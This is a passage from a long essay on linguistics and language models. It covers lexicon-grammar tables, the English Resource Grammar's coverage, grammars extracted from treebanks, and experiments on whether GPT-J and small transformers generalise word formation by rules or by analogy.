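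Gross (1988) describes how his group started from lists of about 12,000 verbs and kept only those on which its members could reproduce each other's judgements. *Lexicon-Grammar and the Syntactic Analysis of French* (Gross, 1984) reports on about 10,000 verbs and 500 properties, each of which is a sentence pattern. For example, one tests whether the verb can have a human subject, and another tests whether it has a passive. The linguists built tables with a row for each verb and a column for each pattern, and entered a plus where the verb fits the pattern and a minus where it doesn't.

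An essay in the magazine Inference gives the example of *écraser*, "to crush". The verb can describe someone crushing garlic (*Il a écrasé l'ail*) or a plane crashing into the sea (*L'avion s'est écrasé en mer*). But Gross rejected *Le pilote a écrasé l'avion en mer*, the word-for-word equivalent of "the pilot crashed the plane into the sea". The two uses fit different patterns, so the group gave them separate entries.

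When the group sorted the rows, the 10,000 verbs fell into about 8,000 classes, or 1.25 verbs per class. Whenever several verbs shared a class, the linguists could find a further property that separated them. Gross (1994) later stated that no two verbs have the same syntactic properties. A verb can even restrict the words used with its object. In one of Gross's English examples, *Bob wants some beer* is acceptable but *Bob loves some beer* is not. Gross concluded that a label such as "transitive verb" does not determine how a verb behaves, so each sentence pattern has to specify its verb.

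These numbers are weaker evidence against general rules than they seem. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties allow about a million combinations. If 10,000 verbs had such properties at random, nearly every verb would have a unique row. Gross's properties are not independent, but there are 500 of them, so a verb can have a unique row even if a general rule determines every sign in it.

The same data also contain broad regularities. Ten patterns of objects cover all the verbs. About 3,700 verbs take a single direct object, and the group found none that takes three objects. Many differences appear only when the verbs are compared on finer properties.

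The description is also finite. Many properties are irrelevant to many verbs, so the group split the data into about 50 tables, which average 200 verbs by 40 properties. The linguists wrote down roughly 400,000 signs in total, more than anyone would read from start to finish.

### Thirty years on one grammar of English

The English Resource Grammar is a hand-written grammar that a computer can use to analyse sentences. Flickinger (2024), in *Implementing a theory at scale*, traces it to a project that began at Stanford 30 years earlier, when researchers needed to analyse fairly short spoken sentences for a translation system. Most of the grammar's information is in the entries for individual words, and a much smaller number of general rules combine those words. For example, one rule joins any word to the complement its entry specifies, and it builds both "involving losses" and "are omitted".

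The grammar's first large test on unfamiliar text went badly. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues ran the 2003 version, which had about 10,500 word entries and 77 rules for building phrases, on 20,000 strings of written British English. Only 32% of the strings consisted entirely of words the grammar could handle. It produced an analysis for 57% of these strings, and 83% of the analysed strings had a correct one, so it correctly analysed about 47% of the strings whose words it could handle.

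Baldwin and colleagues then worked out why the other strings had failed, by rewording each one until the grammar could analyse it. Missing information about words accounted for 40% of the failures. The grammar might list "table" as a noun but not as a verb, or lack an expression such as "off screen". Missing constructions accounted for 39%. Some of these were known gaps, such as addressing someone by name, but nobody had thought of the construction in *He's a hell of a nice guy*. Another 11% of the failures were "garbage", which meant ungrammatical strings or bare lists of names and numbers.

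By 2018 the grammar had a lexicon of 40,000 words and 250 syntactic rules. Flickinger (2018), in *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution*, compared that version with the one from four years earlier on 58,000 sentences. The figures are the percentages of sentences for which an annotator confirmed a correct analysis:

| Text | Earlier version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on open-source software | 79 | 93 |
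| Wikipedia | 80 | 89 |
| General American English (Brown corpus) | 83 | 91 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 88 | 93 |
| Spoken dialogues about meetings and hotels | 92 | 93 |
| Norwegian tourism brochures | 92 | 96 |
| Sentences for learners of English | 94 | 96 |
| Customer emails | 95 | 98 |

The gains were largest for the longer sentences in essays and newspapers. Part of the improvement came from better annotation software. With the older tool, annotators could choose only among the 500 top-ranked analyses of each sentence, which sometimes did not include the right one.

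A grammar with more rules covers more sentences, but it also allows more analyses of each one, and a single sentence can have more than 500. To choose between them, the developers use a maximum-entropy model, the method behind Ratnaparkhi's tagger. *DeepBank* (Flickinger, Zhang and Kordoni) also describes a statistical tagger that guesses the type of any word missing from the lexicon. So the hand-written rules determine which analyses are possible, and the system chooses among them using weights learned from data.

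Coverage counts every sentence that receives an analysis, even if the analysis is wrong. In earlier work on 31,442 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, Flickinger and colleagues found that 92.6% received an analysis, but only 82.6% received a correct one. Most of the gaps came from missing rules or word entries, including those for "news" in "the news that Smith was hired" and "temptation" in "the temptation to spend the money". Perhaps a fifth of the failed analyses ran into limits on time or memory.

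Progress has since slowed. The maintainers of DELPH-IN's *English Resource Grammar* reported in its release notes that it covered 93.77% of 100,000 items in 2023. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) gives 94% for reasonably well-edited English. It describes the grammar, which now has 44,366 word entries, as having the widest coverage of natural text of any formal grammar in any language.

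A complete grammar must also exclude strings that are not English, and coverage doesn't measure this. The earlier version in the table had no general rule for compounds that begin with a plural noun, because speakers reject "flowers garden" and "towels rack". It listed common exceptions, such as "systems" in "systems analyst", one at a time. The 2018 version has a general rule, which helped to analyse 1,055 sentences but also allows "flowers garden". Flickinger doesn't offer a more precise rule that would accept "weapons production" and reject "towels rack".

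Few languages have anything comparable. In *The DELPH-IN Grammary*, Bond and Flickinger (2026) present a collection of 23 such grammars for 17 languages, but describe only five of the languages as having mature grammars with broad coverage. They note that writing and maintaining a grammar of this kind takes substantial expertise.

### Rules read off annotated text

Researchers can also extract a grammar automatically from a *treebank*, a collection of sentences whose structure people have marked by hand. If an annotator has divided a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a program records the rule "a sentence may consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar* (Krotov, Hepple and colleagues, 1998) did this with more than a million words of English.

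The number of rules reached 17,529 and was still rising, although the researchers had hoped it would level off as the program read more text. The number grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much text gave twice as many rules. At that rate, a hundred million words would yield about 175,000 rules.

Krotov and colleagues suspected that the annotators were partly responsible, because they often left out brackets when they were unsure of the structure. Two rules are enough to analyse "the dog and the cat". One builds a noun phrase from "the" and a noun, and the other joins two noun phrases with "and". But if the annotators marked only the outer phrase, the program recorded a new rule for the whole sequence of article, noun, "and", article, noun. Every unusual sequence could produce another rule like this.

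To test the idea, the researchers deleted each rule whose sequence the remaining rules could already build, which left only 1,667 rules. When they added the text in stages and deleted redundant rules after each stage, the number of rules stopped climbing and seemed to approach a limit.

Deleting a redundant rule never makes a sentence impossible to analyse. The 1,667 rules therefore cover every sentence that the 17,529 rules cover, but often assign the wrong structure. The next table gives test results for a slightly smaller grammar. Recall is the percentage of the annotators' phrases that the parser found, and precision is the percentage of the parser's phrases that matched the annotators'.

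| Grammar | Rules | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All extracted rules | 15,421 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Without rules that occurred only once | 7,278 | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| Without any redundant rules | 1,122 | 30.9 | 19.2 |

Some of the redundant rules were right. In *put the book on the table*, "the book" and "on the table" are separate parts of the verb phrase. Without a rule for three-part verb phrases, the parser has to treat "the book on the table" as a single noun phrase, as in *buy the book on the table*. When the researchers used frequencies to decide which redundant rules to keep, they could remove 58% of the grammar with almost no loss of accuracy.

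So part of the endless growth came from incomplete annotation, and rules that occurred only once added almost nothing. The experiment doesn't show how many rules a correct grammar would need. It measured how well a parser recovers phrases, not whether the rules exclude strings that aren't English.

### Why the last sentences are the hardest

Even with perfect annotation, a finite grammar can look endless, because most of its patterns are rare. The linguist George Zipf observed that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as common as the first. Suppose an invented language has exactly a million patterns, including words, idioms and constructions, and they all follow this formula. The share of uses that the n most common patterns account for is then:

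(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

For the top 1,000 patterns, the numerator is about 7.49 and the denominator is about 14.39, which gives 52%. Each additional 16 percentage points requires ten times as many patterns.

A sentence needs several patterns at once, and a grammar that lacks one of them fails on the whole sentence. If a sentence uses ten patterns, chosen independently, the chance that the grammar contains them all is its share of uses raised to the tenth power:

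| Patterns in the grammar | Share of uses covered | Ten-pattern sentences fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The language has a complete grammar by construction, but someone who had written down 100,000 patterns would still fail on five sentences out of six and might conclude that no complete grammar exists.

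Collecting more text would give the same false impression. A sample of a million uses from this language would contain about 217,000 different patterns, and a sample of four million would contain about 510,000. The count more than doubles when the sample quadruples, which is faster than it grew in the treebank, even though the language has only a million patterns. A rising count of rules therefore cannot show that a language has infinitely many.

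It is much easier to write a grammar for English than for the invented language, where covering 94% of sentences would take about 915,000 patterns. The English Resource Grammar achieves the same coverage of English with a few hundred syntactic rules and about 44,000 word entries, plus guesses about unknown words. This is possible because a general rule covers a huge number of specific patterns. For a sentence made of 20 independent pieces, 94% coverage requires handling each piece correctly about 99.7% of the time.

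The grammar still lacks many rare constructions. Flickinger counted how many of the 58,000 sentences benefited from some of the constructions added in 2018. Measurements placed after a noun, as in "Summit hike, 20 km", helped with 65 sentences, and parenthetical adjectives, as in "the parent (subsuming) class", with 24. Passives such as *That author is looked up to by everyone* turned up three times. Each addition takes a linguist's time and has to work with all the existing rules. DELPH-IN's notes record years of such additions, including one for *He arrived a hero and departed a villain*, prompted by a Sherlock Holmes story.

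Most of this tail seems to consist of words. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran the grammar on about 240,000 sentences of news, some written by journalists and most by language models. The sentences used 289 of the grammar's 298 types of syntactic construction, but only 27,311 of its 44,366 word entries. This comparison counts only constructions already in the grammar, so it doesn't measure how many are still missing.

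### Idioms, "let alone" and weighted choices

Some patterns, most familiarly idioms, are too irregular for a general rule and too flexible for a simple list. To "lay down one's arms" is to stop fighting, but other nouns can't freely replace "arms". "Astray" occurs almost only in expressions like "go astray" and "lead someone astray". Gross found so many French idioms that they became one of the main parts of the description. But every change of form that his group found in ordinary sentences, such as turning an active sentence into a passive, also applied to some idioms.

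"Let alone" is harder to list because the phrases it joins can vary freely, as in *Ben can't boil an egg, let alone cook a dinner for ten*. The ordinary grammar of "let" and "alone" doesn't predict this use. The expression joins two phrases, as "and" does, but it usually needs a negative or something close to one. The phrases must also lie on a scale, with the less likely achievement second, so *Ben can't cook a dinner for ten, let alone boil an egg* sounds wrong. In 1988 Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor stated these conditions explicitly in a long article, but the result describes only one expression.

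A grammar that only accepts or rejects sentences also can't explain why a speaker chooses "give her the book" over "give the book to her", since both are grammatical. Joan Bresnan, Anna Cueni and colleagues studied this choice in *Predicting the Dative Alternation* (2007), using 2,360 examples from recorded telephone conversations. Speakers tended to put the recipient first if it was short, already under discussion, a pronoun or a living being. They tended to put the thing given first under the same conditions, so the factors often favored opposite orders.

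No single factor determined which order speakers chose, so Bresnan and colleagues weighted the factors and combined them into a probability, as the film-review classifier does. Suppose the score for putting the recipient first starts at 1, rises by 2 if the recipient is a pronoun and falls by 3 if the thing given is a pronoun. "Give her the book" then scores 3, for a probability of 0.95. "Give her it" scores 0, for a probability of 0.50, and "give Ann it" scores −2, for a probability of 0.12. The real model had more factors and correctly predicted over 90% of the speakers' choices, compared with 79% for always guessing the more common order.

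The formula describes a tendency, not a strict rule, but it is short and explicit, and anyone can read its weights. So linguists may be able to describe part of a language even when they can't find a strict rule for it.

Bresnan and colleagues also found that some supposed rules were only strong tendencies. For example, they found people writing that something "gave the creeps to" someone, though linguists had claimed that "give someone the creeps" has no version with "to". People typically used this version when the recipient was a long phrase, because the usual preference for putting long phrases last outweighed the preference for the idiom's normal word order.

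### What a grammar is supposed to cover

Grammarians answer much of this evidence by saying that coverage of real text is the wrong test. Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Performance includes slips of the tongue, lapses of memory and sentences that people abandon halfway. On this view, a grammar describes competence, so it should not cover everything that people say or write.

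The distinction has some merit. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) cites an experiment in which people produced the correct verb form 85% of the time in sentences such as *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. When someone writes "the keys to the cabinet is", most linguists would call it a mistake and leave the agreement rule unchanged.

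However, mistakes by writers explain few of the English Resource Grammar's failures. In the test on British text, "garbage" and cases where the parser hit its resource limits together made up about 15% of the failures, while missing word entries and constructions made up 79%. English speakers say sentences like *He's a hell of a nice guy* on purpose, so any account of what they know has to include them.

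The distinction between competence and performance can also protect a grammar from valid counterexamples. Futrell and Mahowald point out that nobody observes competence directly. Linguists infer it from performance, including people's judgements about sentences. If they could dismiss any awkward example as a performance error, no evidence would count against their rules. They need a separate reason to call something an error, such as that speakers correct it when they notice it.

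Pullum's view that a brain state cannot make a sentence incorrect also counts against this defence. A reader may not notice the extra "from" in the claim that Watergate was a disaster "from which" Nixon's second term would never "recover from". The defence would be that the reader's internal grammar excludes the sentence, but other mental processes lead the reader to accept it. That explains why the reader accepts the sentence, but not why it is incorrect.

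Chomsky later drew a second distinction, between a language's *core*, which follows from general principles, and its *periphery* of idioms, borrowings and historical leftovers. On this view, a theory of the core doesn't have to account for "let alone" or the 400,000 signs in Gross's tables, because it is meant to explain what languages have in common and how children learn them. It is reasonable to study the regular part of a subject first, but a complete grammar must also describe the periphery. Linguists also need to define the boundary independently of the theory, or "periphery" may just mean whatever the theory has not explained.

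Critics have also questioned the data behind the rules, since linguists often relied on their own judgements and those of a few colleagues. In 2012, Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida tested this with 469 examples from David Adger's widely used syntax textbook, *Core Syntax*. They asked 440 people without training in linguistics to judge the sentences, and at least 98% of the textbook's judgements held up. In 2013, they and Carson Schütze tested a random sample of 148 contrasts between better and worse sentences from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and about 95% held up.

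These results are good evidence that speakers agree about many sentences, so the rules in textbooks describe something real. They count against the broadest version of the idea that there are no fixed facts for a grammar to describe. They don't extend to all of English, because textbook writers choose clear examples. For example, a confident judgement about the idiom "give someone the creeps" turned out to be wrong.

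### Grammar books for language models

Linguists have written grammars of many languages that have almost no digital text. These books are far from complete, but they contain hundreds of pages of rules, and a whole book can fit in a language model's prompt. *Machine Translation from One Book* tested this approach with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that was not in the models' training data. With the book in the prompt, the models could translate between Kalamang and English to some extent.

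A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately and found that almost all of the improvement in the language model's translation came from the examples. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A fine-tuned ordinary translation model performed about as well as the language model with the book.

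The experiment tested whether certain models could apply written explanations while translating, so it doesn't show that rules are useless. A person who had just read a grammar of Kalamang couldn't translate fluently either, even if every rule in it were correct. Aycock and colleagues recommend grammatical descriptions for linguistic tasks and parallel sentences for translation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may make better use of the explanations.

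One way around the problem is to turn the rules into examples. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), a language model extracts rules about word forms and sentence structure from a grammar book, paragraph by paragraph. A model then uses either these rules or whole sections of the book to write sentences for training a translation system.

Other researchers want models to write the grammar. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reviews attempts to have models describe a language from samples of raw text, as a field linguist does. Most of this work fills in missing database entries, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Researchers have also given models puzzles with just enough data for a single correct solution. Working from real samples is much harder because they are incomplete and ambiguous.

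A more direct test is to ask for rules that a computer can run. *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and proprietary models could write formal grammars for Cantonese and English. The models started from sentences or from descriptions of their grammatical structure, and experts scored the percentage of rules that were correct. In the harder version, one grammar had to account for several sentences, so its rules could interfere with each other, as they do in any large grammar.

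A grammar whose rules score well individually can still be faulty, because small error rates add up over hundreds of rules. People's first drafts have the same problem. The developers of the English Resource Grammar run it on thousands of sentences, find the rules that fail and revise them. A language model could do much of that work too, so the labour of writing a grammar would be a smaller obstacle than it has been for the past thirty years.

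## Whether generalisation in language runs on rules or on analogy

A written grammar describes which sentences people accept, but not how a speaker or a language model arrives at them. Either could handle a new word or sentence by applying a rule or by *analogy*, which here means treating the new case like the stored cases it most resembles. The second step of the argument against interpretability assumes that a model which handles language well must hold regularities that no set of rules captures. Whether a model holds such regularities depends partly on which of these methods it uses when it goes beyond its training text.

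### Same answer, different method

Suppose someone invents the adjective "friquish" and asks for the matching noun. A speaker who follows the rule "add '-ness' to any adjective in '-ish'" will answer "friquishness". A speaker without the rule may think of "selfish", "foolish" and "childish", whose nouns all end in "-ness", and give the same answer. When all the similar words behave alike, the answer doesn't show which method the speaker used.

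The best-known dispute over this problem concerned the English past tense. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn verbs into their past tenses. They did not give it the rule "add '-ed'", but it learned to add "-ed" to many verbs, including some it had not seen. They concluded that a mechanism with no explicit rule can produce lawful behaviour. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique in which they pointed, among other things, to the network's errors, such as "membled" for "mailed", which nobody who knew the rule would make.

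Pinker and others later defended a compromise in which a rule produces regular forms, while memory and analogy produce irregular ones. This would explain why people often choose "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", which sounds like "sing" and "ring", although "-ed" is far more common overall. Speakers must store "sang", but they can build "rotated" from "rotate" whenever they need it, so the compromise also predicts that it should not matter how often they have heard "rotated".

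### Two hundred invented adjectives

Researchers can distinguish rules from analogy only in parts of the language where the two give different answers. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, chose nouns that English forms by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity", as in "availability", and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness". Those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

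They tested GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Because its training text, the Pile, is public, they could train two much simpler models on words from the same text and compare these models' choices with GPT-J's.

The Minimal Generalization Learner works with rules. It compares pairs such as "selfish" and "selfishness" and merges what they share into broader rules, such as "use '-ity' after '-tive'". Each rule is scored for reliability by the share of matching words it gets right, adjusted for how few words there are. For a new adjective, the program applies the most reliable rule that fits.

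The other, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. Linguists call it an *exemplar model* because it stores every example. It compares a new adjective with all of them, giving close matches more weight than distant ones, and chooses the ending with more total support.

Hofmann and colleagues trained each program in two ways, once counting every word a single time and once counting every occurrence of it. They then generated 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they recorded which noun GPT-J considered more probable, using twelve different prompts. The table shows how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J, in percent:

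| Adjective ending | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Exemplars, counting words | Exemplars, counting occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The first two rows are ties because both programs always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish". GPT-J almost always chose "-ness" after "-ish" too, though with one prompt it chose "turgeishity" and "prienishity".

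For "-ous", the exemplar model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J's choices significantly more often than the other three models did. For "-ive", it also matched them most often, but its lead over the better rule model was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that analogy best explains GPT-J's choices where the language varies.

The differences are small. With 50 adjectives per ending, leads of 4.6 and 2.6 points amount to about two adjectives and one. The leads also depend on counting every occurrence of a word, since the exemplar model that counts each word once did worse than the better rule model on both endings. Even the best program disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten of the difficult adjectives.

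### How "pepulative" gets its ending

The programs can disagree, as they do on the invented adjective "pepulative". Both rule models predict "pepulativity", because the most reliable rule that fits the word adds "-ity" after "-tive".

The exemplar models form a noun from "pepulative" by comparing it with similar adjectives. Adjectives in "-lative" have 88 nouns in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", so the version that counts each word once also predicts "pepulativity". But one of the closest neighbours is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, while "manipulativity" occurs only 26 times. The version that counts every occurrence therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

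A simplified calculation shows how one close neighbour can outweigh many distant ones. Suppose "manipulative" has a similarity of 0.5 to "pepulative", while ten other adjectives each have a similarity of 0.1 and a noun in "-ity" that occurs 100 times. These numbers are invented, except for the two counts for "manipulative".

| | Support for "-ity" | Support for "-ness" |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words | 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
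| Counting occurrences | 0.5 × 26 + 10 × 0.1 × 100 = 113 | 0.5 × 1,544 = 772 |

### Does frequency matter for regular words?

The ties for "-able" and "-ish" do not rule out a version of the two-mechanism account, in which GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words.

They first checked how much GPT-J had stored. For 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings, it preferred whichever noun was more common in its training text 89.5% of the time. Even for adjectives ending in "-ive", the figure was 84.2%. Only about 65% of the nouns formed from "-ive" adjectives end in "-ity", so GPT-J must have learned about individual words, because a model using only the ending could not have scored nearly as high.

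In a 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues spelled out the rules GPT-J might use to choose between "-ity" and "-ness" when turning adjectives into nouns, such as "use '-ness' after '-ed', '-ing', '-ish' and '-less'". They then took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and measured how strongly the model preferred that noun to the missing one. If GPT-J built nouns with such a rule, its preference should be equally strong for rare and common nouns. But it was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. This held for all ten adjective endings and all twelve prompts.

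Frequency had the least effect on the most regular endings and the greatest effect where "-ity" and "-ness" compete. The degree of competition accounted for about 75% of the variation in this effect. Analogy would produce this pattern. If similar words all take the same ending, they determine the model's choice, but if they take different endings, the model depends more on its memory of the word itself. Similarly, over generations of speakers, the common verbs "say" and "take" have kept their irregular past tenses, while rare ones such as "writhe" have become regular.

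Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the ten endings by rule. This goes somewhat further than their test supports, because the test used words that GPT-J had already seen. A system could store common nouns and still have a rule for new ones, and it would rely more on memory where the rule was less reliable. Training on next-word prediction rewards a model for remembering common strings, however it handles unfamiliar ones. The results are good evidence that GPT-J stores regular forms, which the original two-mechanism account did not expect, but they don't exclude a rule that works alongside memory.

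### People count words, GPT-J counts occurrences

The researchers also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The next table shows how often each program or model agreed with the majority of speakers, in percent:

| | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, counting words | 76.0 | 64.0 |
| Rules, counting words | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Exemplars, counting occurrences | 70.0 | 52.0 |
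| Rules, counting occurrences | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-J | 63.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

Both programs matched people better when they counted each word once rather than every time it occurred. People seem to treat "manipulativeness" as one example of a noun in "-ness", whereas GPT-J behaves more as if each of the word's 1,544 occurrences were a separate example.

People also recognise the parts of rare words. "Precancellation" seems familiar to English speakers although they almost never see or hear it. Hofmann and colleagues compared 1,005 rare words made of recognisable parts with 1,830 other rare words. People in an older survey had rated the words with recognisable parts as more familiar on average, but GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities than the others.

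This evidence comes from one old model and one pair of English endings, which is a narrow basis for claims about language models in general. GPT-4, from 2023, seems to be the only newer model that anyone has given the same test. It matched people even less well than GPT-J did, but the method was different. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities, so the researchers asked it which noun it preferred. A model's stated preference may not match the probabilities it would assign when writing.

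*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tests five kinds of transformer on a pattern in Romance verbs, in which an irregular stem appears in a fixed set of forms. Spanish *tengo* ("I have"), for example, shares its stem with the subjunctive *tenga*. When 10% of their training verbs followed the pattern, the transformers produced the expected stem for 43–49% of invented verbs, compared with 33% for people. When 90% of the training verbs followed it, the transformers' scores fell to 32–42%. One would expect a learner extracting a rule to benefit from more examples of it.

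*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), on the other hand, reports some evidence that current models follow all but the hardest rule in tasks that resemble invented languages. But these tasks test behaviour, so the same difficulty applies as with "friquishness".

### From word endings to constructions

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) makes a much broader claim than one about "-ity" and "-ness", which a defender of core grammar could assign to the irregular edge of English. It argues that people produce and understand new sentences by combining *constructions*, which are stored pairings of a form with a meaning or use. A construction can be a single word, an idiom or a general sentence pattern, and many contain slots that speakers can fill in new ways.

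One of their examples is "X is the new Y". People know instances such as *Orange is the new black* and *50 is the new 40*, and can easily make new ones, such as *Semiconductor chips are the new oil*. A rule that allowed any noun phrase in each slot would also allow *Orange is the new oil*, which makes little sense. Speakers use the pattern when X now has the cultural role that Y used to have.

A construction can also change how people interpret the words in it. "Ago" normally follows a length of time, so listeners take "three rest stops ago" to refer to a time during a journey. Linguists call this *coercion*. Even when a phrase's meaning seems to follow from a simple rule, it can depend on the particular combination of words. A green cube is a cube that is green, but green tea is closer to yellow, and a green card offers a path to citizenship.

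Rules without such details allow sentences that most speakers avoid, such as *Explain him the problem*, which has the same form as *Tell him the problem*. Perek and Goldberg (2017) point out that preschool children who have heard only *It meeked*, with an invented verb, readily say *She meeked it*. Yet speakers rarely make some other generalisations and find them odd, even though they understand them easily. One explanation is *preemption*, in which people hear *explain the problem to him* so often that they learn to avoid *explain him the problem*.

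*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models: Models Coerce, but do not Preempt* (2026) compared models' choices with people's on invented words, so that the models could not rely on remembered examples. If its finding holds up, models can extend constructions to new cases (coercion) but don't reliably learn to avoid an expression from its absence (preemption).

Weissweiler and colleagues use their theory to question common tests of language models. One benchmark checks whether a model that has learned from *Jane gave the cake to John* can handle *Jane gave John the cake*. People's choice between these forms depends on the verb and the context, so a model that doesn't treat them as interchangeable may be behaving like a person. This is a fair criticism of tests whose expected answers haven't been checked against people's judgments. But it doesn't excuse every failure, because a failure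 is humanlike only if people fail in the same way. Weissweiler and colleagues therefore recommend natural examples that people have rated.

The title of their paper overstates their position. They use "rules" to mean strict rules, which ignore context, similarity and frequency, and they accept that some constructions may behave like rules as a "limiting case". They estimate that a language has hundreds of thousands of constructions, which would make a complete description very long, but a linguist can still write down the conditions on each one, as Weissweiler and colleagues do for "X is the new Y".

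### Rules as descriptions and rules as mechanisms

The success of language models has renewed a wider argument about linguistic theory. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that these models refute Chomsky's approach to language. The linguist Roni Katzir replied that they are poor theories of how people process language. In another reply, Jordan Kodner and colleagues compared the models to jet engines, which can fly but are of little use to an ornithologist studying birds.

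Futrell and Mahowald reject both extremes in their 2026 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which appeared with replies from other researchers. They think language models strengthen the case for theories in which categories have fuzzy edges and grammar emerges from use. One study they cite found that BERT represents the subjects of passive sentences as less typical subjects than those of active sentences. Even so, they regard traditional grammatical structure as real.

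Futrell and Mahowald distinguish a rule that describes behaviour from a rule that produces it. A network may get subject–verb agreement right through many messy calculations, none of which matches the category "subject". "The verb agrees with its subject" would still be a short and useful description of what the network does. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens predict human movements from atomic physics alone but miss that someone is going to a café because they want coffee.

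One experiment is hard to explain by resemblance between word sequences. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood next to its subject, so the text fitted two patterns equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or with the nearest noun before it. The patterns conflict in a sentence such as *The key to the cabinets is on the table*, because the subject is "key" and the nearest noun is "cabinets". The networks tended to predict "is", as people do. They had learned something about sentence structure, even though word order alone would have been enough for the training text. What they learned could be a rule, but it could also be analogy between learned representations that already encode which word is the subject.

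One of the replies, *Large language models are not about natural language* by Johan Bolhuis, Andrea Moro and colleagues, rejects the whole comparison. In their view, people build sentences with a mental system that combines words into nested structures, and children acquire it from very little input. Language models calculate probabilities over flat strings and need enormous amounts of text.

Bolhuis and colleagues' main evidence concerns "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language uses. For example, a rule might place a marker exactly four words after each verb, whatever the sentence's structure. They argue that children cannot acquire patterns like this but language models can. An earlier study by Futrell, Mahowald and others found that a GPT-2-type model learned English faster than altered versions of English. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the model did worst on randomly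 shuffled words, which are not a language, and that the differences between English and the other versions were small or absent. They also cite later work in which models learned English equally well forwards and backwards.

This is a serious objection to treating language models as models of children. It is less relevant to whether the models use rules, since a model that learned to place a marker four words after the verb might well have learned a rule. The position also conflicts with the second step of the argument against interpretability. If human language is based on rules, any regularities in a model that are not rules come from how the model approximates language, and the model's good performance doesn't prove that language requires them.

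In another reply, Ármannsson and colleagues report that Icelandic speakers consistently accepted sentences with one kind of gender agreement and rejected those without it. The researchers also tested language models, and none reliably made the same judgements. A rule would explain the speakers' sharp distinction well, but the result doesn't show how they arrive at their judgements.

### A pattern that similarity gets wrong

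Transformers are not limited to analogy, however GPT-J handles adjectives. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested small transformers on a task where copying the answer from similar cases gives the wrong result.

The task uses a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on the cell and its two neighbours. It becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. This gives eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld the answer for one of them. Suppose the missing pattern is 111, whose correct answer is 1:

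| Known patterns | Digits that differ from 111 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

The three patterns closest to the missing one all have the answer 0. The three with the answer 1 are further away, so they can't outweigh the closest three if closer patterns count for more. Gray proves that a range of standard similarity-based methods must get the missing pattern wrong.

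The transformers could still get the missing answer right because they had to predict several steps in a row. A wrong guess for the missing pattern caused errors in later steps, which training did check against the correct values. Two-layer transformers recovered the missing answer in only 8 of 80 short training runs. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, they succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. Gray then analysed two fully successful networks and found that they computed the odd-or-even rule exactly.

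In a second task, a transformer had to work out which two operations connected a series of numbers. It trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and then did better than the similarity-based methods on the missing pair.

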